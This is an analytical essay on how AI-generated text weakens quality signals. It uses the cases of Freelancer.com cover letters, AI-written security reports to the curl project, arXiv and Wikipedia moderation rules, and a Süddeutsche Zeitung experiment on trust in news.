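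The 4% to 9% rise in the error rate is small compared with the halving on Freelancer.com, but these texts had little information to lose. Half of the writers were experts, so an evaluator who answered "50%" every time, without reading, would have had an average squared error of 0.25. The evaluators did worse, scoring 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it. Across both conditions, they put the chance that the writer was an expert above 60% for 36% of the experts' texts and 32% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. They were also survey participants who were paid by the hour and hired nobody, and employers with their own money at stake may read more carefully.

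In the theory that Cowgill and colleagues propose, AI can weaken or strengthen a signal, depending on who gains more from the tool. If novices gain as much as experts or a little more, the two groups become harder to separate. If experts gain much more, the groups become easier to separate. Writers from non-English-speaking countries fitted the second case, perhaps because someone who knows the trade's vocabulary can guide ChatGPT better. With ChatGPT, evaluators' squared errors fell by roughly a sixth for these writers and rose by about as much for writers from English-speaking countries. ChatGPT did not reduce evaluators' uncertainty for either group.

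Employers who use AI to read cover letters may only replace one poor signal with another. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference unrelated to the candidate's quality.

### From job letters to web pages

Web readers seldom get the feedback that employers do, but evidence from Freelancer.com suggests that people can become suspicious without it. Few employers on the site hire often enough to learn from their own mistakes, yet employers gave letters less weight within a month. Those who had hired before the launch cut the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for those who had not. The experienced group had previously relied on letters more, and the two groups ended up giving them almost the same weight. Employers apparently became suspicious because they knew about ChatGPT or saw dozens of suddenly polished letters.

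Web readers also know that AI can write polished text, but they rarely see fifty answers to the same request side by side. Without that comparison or any later correction, they may discount polish far too little or far too much. The public's fears in Dolezal and colleagues' survey hint that readers discount it too much.

Web readers also have less evidence beyond the text itself than employers on Freelancer.com do. A worker's reputation there comes from paying customers, and the platform records it under one account. No one keeps such a record for the open web, where even an established address can change hands. Cui and colleagues give the same warning about first-time job seekers and college applicants, who have no reviews to show. Freelancer.com also limits how many bids a worker can send each month, from 6 on the free plan to 100 on Plus, while nothing limits how many pages a publisher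 can put online. Even with those limits, applications per coding job in Galdin and Silbert's data more than doubled, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after it.

The comparison between cover letters and web content is weakest where people want the text itself. A cover letter matters to an employer only as evidence about its writer, but a recipe that works is useful however little effort went into it. Galdin and Silbert similarly argue that making writing easier does damage when the sender wants to persuade, but can help when the sender only wants to inform. The Freelancer.com result should therefore apply best to pages that sell something and make claims readers cannot test for themselves, such as a clinic's description of its own treatments.

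## Security reports to the curl project

The maintainers of curl can check a security report against the code, whereas an employer on Freelancer.com learns whether a cover letter was a good guide only when the work is done. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it is included in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, estimates in *The pressure*, a blog post from May 2026, that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. He works with a security team of seven and publishes counts of the reports it receives. In 2025 AI-written reports swamped the team with false alarms. Within the first few months of 2026, such reports were revealing more real flaws than the team could comfortably fix.

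### The bounty and the flood

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). Reports came in through HackerOne, a platform that handles them for many organisations. Rewards typically ranged from about $500 for a minor vulnerability to almost $5,000 for a serious one, according to Stenberg (2024), *curl bug-bounty stats*. By October 2024 the team had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 (15.4%).

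Most reports were wrong even then, but the bad ones were usually easy to dismiss. In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, an interview from early 2026, Stenberg said that a report with some substance used to mean that its sender had spent time thinking, testing and verifying. Detail was a costly signal in Spence's sense, because describing a flaw was far easier for someone who had found one.

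Language models have made it harder to tell bad reports from good ones by their appearance. On 28 December 2023 a stranger sent a neat report in proper English, with a proposed fix. Stenberg thought it looked better than the average first report. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging it, he had read the code three times without finding the flaw. He concluded that there wasn't one only that afternoon, after the sender had given a string of confused answers. Another convincing report, from May 2025, included a log of a debugging session. The log was fake and the function named in the report did not exist, according to a talk by Stenberg recounted in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026).

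In his weekly email of 2 January, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) reported that the curl project received 181 security reports in 2025, up from 86 in 2024. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reported that by early July 2025 about 5% of that year's reports had proved real, and about 20% were recognisable "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-made reports. Stenberg suspected AI was behind many of the others.

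Attempts to filter the senders failed. A form asking whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Stenberg rejected an entry fee because international payments are hard to manage and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. On 31 January 2026 he ended the bounty, which had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and moved reporting to GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code.

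### The reversal in spring 2026

GitHub's reporting system emailed reports in full, which is not secure, and gave the curl team no way to publish the invalid ones. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the move to GitHub a mistake and returned reporting to HackerOne from 1 March, still without a reward. He wondered whether this would bring back the flood of reports.

Reports did arrive in large numbers, but they were good. On 22 April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report now involved AI, that 15% to 16% were proving to be vulnerabilities, and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By late May, the team was getting more than one a day.

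The share of reports that point to a real problem has recovered to above its old level. Around the start of 2024, Stenberg counted 64 vulnerabilities and 77 ordinary bugs among the 415 reports received so far, or 34%. In his November post *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he wrote that about 43% of reports had described an ordinary bug for most of 2026. Vulnerabilities bring the share that point to a real problem to well over half.

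Writing style stopped helping the curl team tell real reports from false ones. Stenberg told an audience in February 2026 that he recognised machine-made reports by their politeness, perfect English and endless bullet points, at a time when only one report in 20 or 30 was real. By April, the good reports also read as though AI had written them. Nearly every report then shared that style, so its likelihood ratio was about 1. Rejecting every report that sounded like AI would have saved the team hours in 2025, but a few months later it would have discarded most of the real findings.

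### Counting the hours

The team reads 20 reports for each real vulnerability when 5% of reports are confirmed, and about 7 when 15% are. Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours apiece. The table is based on 3.5 hours of work per report and applies the rounded rates to each year's volume.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026, as a yearly rate |
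|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 86 | 181 | about 360 |
| Share confirmed | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Real vulnerabilities | 13 | 9 | 54 |
| False or lesser reports | 73 | 172 | 306 |
| Hours of reading per real vulnerability | 23 | 70 | 23 |
| Hours of reading per week | 6 | 12 | 24 |

In 2025 the team did twice as much reading as the year before and found fewer real vulnerabilities. The actual reading time was probably higher, because a plausible false report takes longer to dismiss than a clumsy one. In spring 2026 the team did no more reading per real vulnerability than in 2024, but four times as much per week. If Stenberg reads every report, his six colleagues must together spend about 17 hours a week on reports. He wrote in 2025 that they might each have only three hours a week for curl, or 18 hours in total.

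### Reward, platform or better tools

Within about two months, curl stopped paying for security reports and moved its reporting to GitHub and back. AI tools that search code for flaws improved over the same period. When asked on social media what he had done differently, Stenberg (who posts as bagder) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

The arithmetic supports him on the rise in real findings. Ending a reward can discourage people from sending rubbish, but it doesn't help anyone find a flaw. If real reports had stayed at the 2025 level of about nine a year and only false ones had fallen, the confirmed share would have reached 15% at about 60 reports a year. curl was receiving reports at six times that rate, with six times as many real ones. People were also using good tools before the bounty ended. In *Daniel's week* of 13 December, Stenberg (2025) noted that people had used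 AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

The platform seems to have affected the number of reports. Only eight arrived during the month on GitHub, compared with about 15 a month in 2025, and new ones came in as soon as HackerOne reopened (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 27 February). One of the eight was real, which is weak evidence of an early recovery, because at the old rate of 5% a batch of eight would contain at least one real report about a third of the time. The platform is a poor explanation for the better quality, since HackerOne hosted both the worst months and the best. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen, in *New problem*, that HackerOne had done basically nothing new that could explain it.

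The reason the false reports disappeared is much less clear. Their senders may have lost interest without the money, or they may have been just as careless but with tools that now gave correct answers. Stenberg's public ridicule of bad reports and the press coverage when the bounty closed may have deterred others.

The evidence on whether bounties attract slop is mixed. Stenberg (2026) observed in *Daniel's week* of 20 March that obvious slop was rarer than before curl's bounty ended. But in the year before it ended, the number of reports to curl rose sharply while other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, saw little change, so a bounty alone does not cause a surge in reports. At Stenberg's February talk, someone from a project that had never paid for reports said that theirs had still risen by 600%.

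A comparison with projects that kept paying rewards would help, but nobody has published one with confirmed rates. Stenberg informally asked other maintainers, and people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same change. Many of these projects do not use HackerOne, which makes the platform an even less likely cause. However, the poll reached only those who happened to see it, and his list does not record which projects paid rewards. Reward money was also becoming scarcer elsewhere. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused its payouts that spring, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026. Better tools are therefore the most likely cause of the increase in real reports, while the end of the bounty may partly explain the drop in false ones.

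### When the reports are true

False content and too much valid content are different problems. Better filtering helps with false reports, since the team can forget each one once it has dismissed it. A true report creates more work. Someone has to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code, and explain it to users. Roughly,

hours of work = reports × (hours to read one + share confirmed × hours to repair one)

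If each repair takes a hypothetical ten hours, repairs would take about 720 hours a year at the 2025 volume and about 1,800 at the spring 2026 volume. The work would grow two and a half times while the number of reports doubles. These hours don't include fixing ordinary bugs.

The team cannot solve this by ignoring machine-made reports. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher using the company's code scanner reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, and attackers can run similar tools. Projects now often receive several reports of the same flaw within days. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-balancing program HAProxy, said in the Elektroniktidningen discussion that this makes it pointless to keep such flaws secret while a fix is under way.

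curl first tried rest. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except under paid support contracts. For that month, reporting to curl was close to a closed channel, but the reason was exhaustion and not distrust. The backlog that the team feared did not appear. Seven reports came in during the first week of August, and one was real, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, of 8 August.

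Since 26 October, people have had to report minor and moderate vulnerabilities as public issues on curl's GitHub page, and only severe ones stay private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the severe level. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains that anyone can now comment on whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is. He hopes outsiders will share the work, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. The team has also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

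Overload pushed curl towards openness, whereas the forecast was a retreat to closed channels. Trustworthy reports were no longer scarce, and the project now lacked people to deal with them. Opening up would have made little sense in 2025, when outsiders would have spent their time on flaws that did not exist.

### Why a script keeps its value

Stenberg asks reporters to include a reproducer, a script the team can run to see the fault happen. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, but he says it now takes "just a prompt or two". If reproducers were informative only because they were hard to write, they should have lost their value along with detailed prose.

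Scripts that reproduce a flaw have kept their value as evidence because the curl team can run them. A paragraph describing a flaw takes the same effort to write whether or not the flaw exists, but a script has to make the real program misbehave on someone else's machine, and persuasive text can't make that happen. Even if anyone could write a script without effort, working ones would still turn up far more often with real faults than with imaginary ones, so the likelihood ratio would stay high. The fake debugging log of May 2025 doesn't count against this, because it only described a test and the team had no more reason to believe it than the rest of the text.

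Automatic tests protect curl in a similar way when people propose changes to its code. About 200 tests run on each proposal before a maintainer needs to look at it. When Stenberg closed the bounty, he reported no slop problem with these proposals, although other projects had one.

A script can show what a program does, but people still have to judge whether that behaviour is a fault and whether it could hurt anyone. In November, curl received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanner, with scripts to demonstrate them. The team agreed that 41 pointed to real problems, but classed only five as vulnerabilities and the other 36 as ordinary bugs. One of the remaining four reports had correct and faulty behaviour reversed, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described.

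The sender's identity matters little because the check works for anyone's script. Most of curl's reporters are strangers to the project and many use pseudonyms, and Stenberg writes that their age, experience and employer are irrelevant. A newcomer with a working script can get the same hearing as a professional, which is not true at arXiv and Wikipedia, whose gates depend on who the author is.

Few web pages contain anything a reader can run. Readers can test a spreadsheet formula or a piece of code from an unknown site, after which its polish hardly matters, but they can't test a page about a drug's side effects this way.

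## arXiv and Wikipedia

Readers can't check a scientific paper or an encyclopedia article by running it, as the curl team does with a script, so arXiv and Wikipedia have had to deal with AI text in other ways. arXiv, a free archive where scientists post papers before peer review, now relies more on who an author is and who vouches for them. Wikipedia, which volunteers write, still judges mainly the text and its sources, although it has banned most AI writing.

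### What a moderator can see in thirty seconds

arXiv holds about three million papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Its moderators do not peer-review them. According to Physics Today (2026), about 300 volunteer experts check that each submission is a scientific paper that a journal editor might send to a referee. Ralph Wijers, an astrophysicist who chaired arXiv's editorial council in January 2026, said that as a moderator he spent about 30 seconds on each paper, because he could spare no more than half an hour a day.

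In that time a moderator can see whether a paper has a method, references and a sensible subject, but not whether its results are true. This check works only while it is hard to write something that looks like a paper. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, Boboris (2026) explained that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce submissions, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who went far beyond it.

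arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Gault (2026) reported that computer-science submissions grew sixfold in those last two years, while Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's new rules, gives the same growth for the artificial-intelligence category alone. Avasthi's version must be the right one. All of arXiv grew by about 19,800 monthly submissions, so computer science could have grown sixfold only if it had started with fewer than 4,000 of the 20,569, and it is one of arXiv's largest fields.

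The strain on moderators comes from papers that need a second look. At 30 seconds each, September's submissions would take 336 hours, or a little over an hour per moderator for the month. But if one paper in ten took 20 minutes, a hundred papers would take about four hours instead of 50 minutes. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the number of submissions held for review had risen even faster than the rejection rate, though he gave no figures for either. September's submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

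### Five rules in eleven months

| In force or announced | Rule | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science need proof of peer review | Referees at a journal or conference |
| 21 January 2026 | A first-time author can no longer get in on an institutional email address alone | An established arXiv author |
| 11 February 2026 | Every paper needs a full English version | The language of the text |
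| 14 May 2026 | Unchecked AI output brings a one-year ban | Errors in the text |
| 1 October 2026 | Each submitter may send two new papers a month and have three active at once | A count |

arXiv announced the October 2025 rule in *Attention Authors* (2025). Review articles summarise existing research and position papers argue for an opinion, so neither needs new results, and a language model can write one from other people's papers. arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", as 404 Media reported. arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement, because it had never officially promised to take such articles and had accepted them at the moderators' discretion. Some authors have other outlets. The Stanford Digital Repository offered to host the affected papers, but only for Stanford's own authors.

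AI affected the English rule differently, because machine translation made the rule easier to meet. Only about 1% of submissions were in other languages, and Wijers said that growth in submissions and the arrival of free translation software good enough for the job prompted the change. Many French mathematicians still objected to it.

Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer-science section, announced the ban on social media. It covers only careless use of AI. arXiv allows authors to work with AI if they disclose significant use and take responsibility for the result. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what the model wrote. Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, were references to works that do not exist and leftover messages from the model to its user, such as an offer to revise a summary or an instruction to fill in a table with real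 numbers. According to The Next Web, a moderator finds the evidence, a section chair confirms it, and the author can appeal.

The blog Economist Writing Every Day notes that the penalty falls on all the listed authors, though Sigurðsson said this holds only if they agreed to be listed. In a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the group to find and discipline the member responsible. Dietterich said that after the year, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. Sigurðsson later said that arXiv asks this only of some authors, depending on the offence, and typically lifts the condition after three such papers.

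### A newcomer's first paper

In 2025, a doctoral student who had written her first paper in mathematics could register with her university email address, and arXiv would normally endorse her automatically. She would upload the paper, and it would appear on the site after a moderator looked it over.

She now needs more than an institutional address. According to arXiv's help page *Math Endorsement*, arXiv endorses her automatically if she has that address and has claimed, in her arXiv account, an earlier paper that a co-author submitted. Otherwise she starts a submission, chooses a category and receives an email with a link for an endorser. She can ask her supervisor, or open recent papers on her subject and click a link that shows which of their authors may endorse. Endorsers must have posted several papers in the field in recent years. They have to check that her paper belongs in the field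 and that she knows the basics, but not that the paper is correct. When one agrees, her paper goes to the moderators as before.

An individual scientist now has to vouch for researchers whose university email address used to be enough. A student whose supervisor posts on arXiv can get an endorsement with one email. Researchers without a university already needed an endorser, so nothing changed formally for them. People with an institutional address but no colleague on arXiv lost a way in, perhaps because they work at a small college or in a country where few people use the site.

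The change makes sense if the address had lost its value as a signal. It showed that a university had admitted or hired someone, but it was little evidence of the quality of their paper. That mattered less when writing a paper took months, which deterred most casual attempts. Wijers said the rule was mainly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, according to Library Learning Space (2026), which summarised a report in *Science*. He also said a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions were AI-generated.

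In the *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for a provisional route for people without endorsers and then, after disclosing a disability, for an accommodation. arXiv answered that it could not make exceptions. Finding a stranger willing to endorse a submission is getting harder. Monperrus, who publishes a protocol for handling endorsement requests, writes that generative AI has increased the number he receives. The first of his three conditions is a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity, so anyone who wants his endorsement for an open archive must first prove their identity to a commercial social network. Some other established authors refuse every request.

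Endorsement is also open to abuse. An endorser may know only that the applicant seems plausible, and a dishonest one could sell endorsements. A similar market already exists. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, found that paper mills, businesses that sell authorship, had offered many conference papers for sale before anyone submitted them. arXiv can revoke an endorser's right to endorse, which gives honest scientists a reason to be careful. But authors need endorsement only to enter a field, so it does nothing about those already inside. By October, Dietterich was blaming the overload on "a relatively small proportion of authors" who send in many poor papers.

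### Whether the rules have worked

Monthly arXiv submissions have kept rising despite the endorsement rule and the October cap. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that they averaged about 24,000 when the endorsement rule began and passed 30,000 for the first time in March. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives a record 42,152 for October, 4.4% more than in September. Between March and September the average monthly rise was about 5%.

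One month is too little to judge the cap, and the total might have been even higher without the endorsement rule. The total is also a poor measure of either rule, because a cap of two a month does not affect anyone who submits one or two. Counts of first-time authors and monthly rejection rates would be much better measures.

The cap is easy to get around because it applies to the submitter and not to co-authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same, while a laboratory that finishes three papers at once has to wait. Rejected submissions also count toward the cap, which may deter authors from sending unusual work. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

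Evidence on quality is scarce, but counts of invented references give some idea of the scale of the problem. Zhao and colleagues, including arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 of them in papers posted on four preprint sites in 2025, and estimated that thousands of papers containing them would appear on arXiv every year. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv's staff can rule on so many cases and hear the appeals. He argues that careless authors will have little reason to stop if only a few are punished.

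An invented reference is strong evidence that a paper's authors were careless, but its absence shows little. Suppose that one in ten papers by authors who never checked the model's output contains one, and one in a thousand papers by careful authors does, perhaps through a garbled title. Invented references are then 100 times as common in the careless papers. A paper without one is still almost as likely to be careless as before, because 90% of the careless papers contain none. Authors who run a program to check that their references exist will always pass this test, and their paper may still report an experiment that nobody did. Sigurðsson said that tools for spotting AI output have a short useful life, since models improve and users adapt to whatever arXiv does.

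Sending suspect authors to peer review assumes that referees do better. The Next Web describes a study in *The Lancet* that searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. About one paper in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, and some of these papers had passed peer review. If arXiv's "thousands" means 3,000 out of some 290,000 papers a year, its rate is about one in 100. The two studies used different methods and cover different fields, but the comparison suggests that fake references are less common in journals than on arXiv, and that the rate in journals is rising quickly.

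### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Almost anyone can edit an English Wikipedia article without giving a name. To create a new article directly, an editor needs an account that is at least four days old and has made at least ten edits. Newer users can submit a draft for volunteers to review. Wikipedia introduced the account requirement in 2018, years before ChatGPT. The requirement does not make contributors prove who they are, and Wikipedia has not responded to AI by requiring degrees or endorsements.

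Wikipedia's editors have instead made rules about the text. In August 2025 they let administrators delete some AI-written pages without the usual week of discussion. A page qualifies if it contains words a chatbot addressed to its user, references that do not exist, or citations that make no sense, such as a paper about beetles in an article on computing. arXiv bans authors on similar grounds, but Wikipedia deletes the page and usually lets the author keep editing.

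In November 2025 Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. They widened it in March 2026 to cover generating or rewriting any article text. Editors may still use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, and to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know both languages well enough to check the result. Under the guideline, style alone does not justify sanctions against an editor, because some people naturally write like a language model.

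Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, which started in late 2023, do much of the clean-up. They collect phrases that suggest AI writing, tag suspect articles, and remove claims that the sources do not support. One early find was a long article about an Ottoman fortress that never existed, with well-formatted references to invented books.

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) used two detectors, set so that they would wrongly flag 1% of older articles. The detectors flagged over 5% of the English articles created in August 2024 as AI-generated. The flagged articles tended to be worse, and many promoted their subject or took a side in a controversy. The 5% figure predates all of these rules, so it can't show whether they have reduced AI text.

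### What a citation can prove

Wikipedia asks its editors to cite a reliable published source for anything that someone is likely to challenge. A reader who doubts a sentence can follow the citation, and any editor can remove a claim that has none. An editor who wants to keep the claim must supply the evidence, so critics do not have to prove it false. A correction helps all later readers, and because the site keeps every past version of a page, others can undo a bad one.

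A citation alone is now a weak trust signal, since a model can produce a perfectly formatted one in a second. Some fakes are easy to expose because the last digit of a book's ISBN depends on the other digits. An ISBN made up at random has only a one-in-ten chance of being valid, and the chance that three are all valid is one in a thousand.

Citations to real sources that don't contain the claim are a bigger problem than invented sources. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, reported in January 2026 that Pangram, the detector Pew used on the wider web, had flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles by its participants. About a dozen of the flagged articles (7%) had invented sources, while more than two thirds contained a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant publication that did not contain the information. The articles come from one training programme,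 so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

A program can catch the dozen, but for the others someone has to find and read the source, which may be in print or behind a paywall. Checking a citation gives the same kind of protection as running one of curl's scripts, but it can take a person several minutes, while a script runs in seconds. At five minutes each, an article's 20 citations take over an hour and a half to check, and a model can write the article in a minute. This is probably the best argument for banning AI text outright, because an editor with good evidence that a model wrote the text can then remove it without disproving each sentence. The ban is hard to enforce against anyone who edits out the obvious signs, and arXiv has the same problem.

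Review after publication also depends on readers who are willing to do it. Many Wikipedia volunteers started as visitors who noticed a mistake, so the site may have fewer reviewers in the future as it loses visits to AI summaries.

### Judging the author or judging the text

Three of arXiv's measures rely on credentials. They require endorsement for newcomers, peer review for computer-science surveys, and peer review for authors who return from a ban. In each case arXiv accepts someone else's approval in place of its own judgment of the paper. But the cap applies equally to famous professors and beginners, and arXiv looks only at the text when deciding on a ban. Nobody has lost the right to read anything, so arXiv now depends more on credentials but remains open to readers.

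AI helped cause the change, but arXiv has required endorsements of some newcomers since 2004, and its submissions were already growing steadily. AI sped up that growth and weakened the quick check that moderators relied on. Some of the growth is legitimate, since AI helps researchers write code and analyse data faster, and a cap restricts their work along with the slop.

Avasthi proposes judging the work itself. Authors would attach raw data, code and a version history, and machines would check whether the statistics follow from the data. Papers with such a trail would go through quickly and the rest would wait. This would bring arXiv closer to curl, and it would suit computational work best. A clinician's case report offers little for a machine to test, and a mathematical proof has no raw data, though software can increasingly check proofs line by line. Models may also learn to fabricate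 data that pass the statistical checks, so a trail would take effort to fake but would not prove that the work is sound.

Wikipedia can stay open partly because it forbids original research. Each claim should already appear in a published source, so a stranger can check it without expertise in the subject. arXiv, by contrast, exists to publish new claims. Wikipedia still depends on credentials, but those of its sources rather than its contributors. It prefers newspapers with editors and journals with referees, and generally treats an arXiv paper as self-published, acceptable only if its author is a recognised expert. An anonymous contributor can write about medicine because the facts come from refereed journals. If more invented material gets past the referees, more false claims will pass Wikipedia's citation checks.

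## The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment: do doubtful readers turn to trusted news?

Wikipedia prefers newspapers as sources because editors stand behind what they print. Ordinary readers might come to prefer them too, once they can no longer tell genuine pictures and articles from generated ones. Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, expected this because trustworthiness becomes valuable if it becomes scarce, as he said in an interview excerpted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. An edited newspaper that sells online subscriptions is a credentialed and closed channel, so a retreat from the open web should show up in its records.

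Campante and three colleagues ran an experiment at the Süddeutsche Zeitung to test whether doubtful readers turn to trusted news. The Munich daily, which broke the Panama Papers story about offshore companies, is Germany's largest newspaper apart from the tabloids. In 2024 it had about 260,000 printed copies and 285,000 online subscribers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the answer, and one of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works there. But *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), a public registry entry, listed the outcomes before the experiment began.

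### Two quizzes with similar pictures

The results come mainly from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, a set of slides by Campante, Durante and colleagues from July 2026. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* invited readers to take a short quiz, through emails to subscribers and a pop-up shown to 1% of its website's visitors. The 17,199 people who took part were randomly assigned to two groups.

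One group saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real picture and one AI-generated one, and had to say whether the left, the right, both or neither was generated. The control group saw similar pairs in which every picture was real, and had to name the countries where they were taken. Both quizzes took about four minutes.

Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, compared with 88% of the questions about countries. Picking left or right at random would have scored 50% on the AI quiz. The slides tabulate scores and difficulty ratings for 8,467 readers, of whom 207 got all three answers right and 3,063 got none.

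On a scale from 0 to 6, 84% of the people who took the AI quiz rated its difficulty at 4 or above, compared with 7% of the control group. Some of the differences in the two groups' later behavior could therefore be the effect of doing badly on a test. Campante and colleagues found that people in the control group who thought their quiz was hard behaved no differently from the rest, but few people in that group had struggled, so this check is weak.

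### More worry and slightly less trust

After the quiz, readers rated how problematic it was that people can now easily create and spread realistic disinformation. The control group's average was already about 5.5 out of 6. The AI quiz raised the average rating by 0.22 points (0.31 standard deviations), equivalent to roughly one reader in five moving up a point.

Trust fell for every outlet in the survey.

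| Outlet | Average trust in the control group (0 to 3) | Change due to the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| Bild (a tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by the same amount as if one reader in fifty had lowered their rating by a single step. Trust in the outlets that readers already distrusted fell proportionally far more, by about 12% for X compared with less than 1% for the newspaper.

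The slides report that trust fell by 0.05 standard deviations, while the abstract of an earlier version with the same title, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), reports 0.1. Both may be right, since the slides' regression tables show that trust in each single outlet fell by between 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, and an index combining all six outlets fell by about 0.09. For trust in the newspaper itself, 0.05 is the better figure. Either effect is small, and far short of the general distrust that Ferrara warns of.

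### More visits and fewer cancellations

The researchers could link the quiz to browsing and subscription records for about 6,000 participants, nearly all of them subscribers. These records matter more than the survey because they show what readers did when nobody was asking them about AI.

In the three days after the quiz, readers who had taken the AI version made 2.5% more visits to the newspaper's pages than the control group, after adjusting for each reader's earlier habits. That is 0.11 extra visits a day on an average of 4.7. The gain faded from 0.08 extra visits a day over the first five days to 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03 over the next three five-day periods, and only the first of these four estimates is clearly different from zero. Over the 20 days, the gain totals a little over one extra visit per reader, compared with an average of about 92 visits.

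The effect on subscriptions took longer to appear. After two months, the groups did not differ reliably. After five months, the share of readers who still subscribed was 1.2 percentage points higher among those who had taken the AI quiz. (The 2025 abstract gives 1.1%, but the unit is percentage points.) About 4 in 100 control subscribers had cancelled, compared with about 3 in 100 quiz takers, a drop of roughly a third.

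The one-third difference in cancellations rests on only about 37 people. Of the 6,158 subscribers compared, some 126 in the control group cancelled, against some 89 of the rest. The margin of error runs from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. It is also a little odd that a four-minute quiz had its largest effect months after the extra visits had died away. One possible reason is that only 36% of the tracked readers had the standard monthly subscription, and others may have had to wait before they could cancel.

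Campante and colleagues estimate that the better retention would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper, or about €1.60 for each online subscriber. They ruled out some other explanations for the extra visits. Readers came on their own initiative, not through links on social media, and the extra visits were not to articles about AI. Visits to sports articles did not rise. Visits to politics and economics articles seem to account for the gain, although that estimate is not statistically significant for readers as a whole.

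### How demand can rise while trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain the combination with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and each outlet gives them a noisy signal of the truth. The variance of the noise measures how far the outlet's reports tend to stray from the truth, and readers want less of an outlet as its variance grows.

1. AI adds the same amount of noise, Δ, to every outlet. A good newspaper loses some of its advantage, because it is no longer so much more accurate than the rest.
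2. A trustworthy newspaper can check pictures and sources, and so undo part of the damage. Its variance rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. A newspaper that catches nine tenths of the new noise has an α of 0.1.
3. The newspaper is now less accurate than before, so trust in it falls. But its rivals have got worse faster, and demand for the newspaper can rise.

An invented example shows when it does. A reader follows a newspaper with a variance of 1 and a social media feed with a variance of 4, and divides their attention between them so as to get the most accurate picture overall. If the errors of the two sources are independent, the best division is

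newspaper's share = feed's variance / (feed's variance + newspaper's variance)

which gives the newspaper 4/5, or 80%. AI then adds noise with a variance of 2.

| | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Newspaper's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| AI harms both equally (α = 1) | 3 | 6 | 67% |
| Newspaper undoes half the harm (α = 0.5) | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| Newspaper undoes nine tenths (α = 0.1) | 1.2 | 6 | 83% |

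In the last row, readers trust the newspaper less than before but read it more. When the newspaper undoes only half the harm, it still loses readers to the feed, even though it does better than its rivals. The turning point is at α = 0.25, so in this example a newspaper has to remove more than three quarters of the new noise to gain readers.

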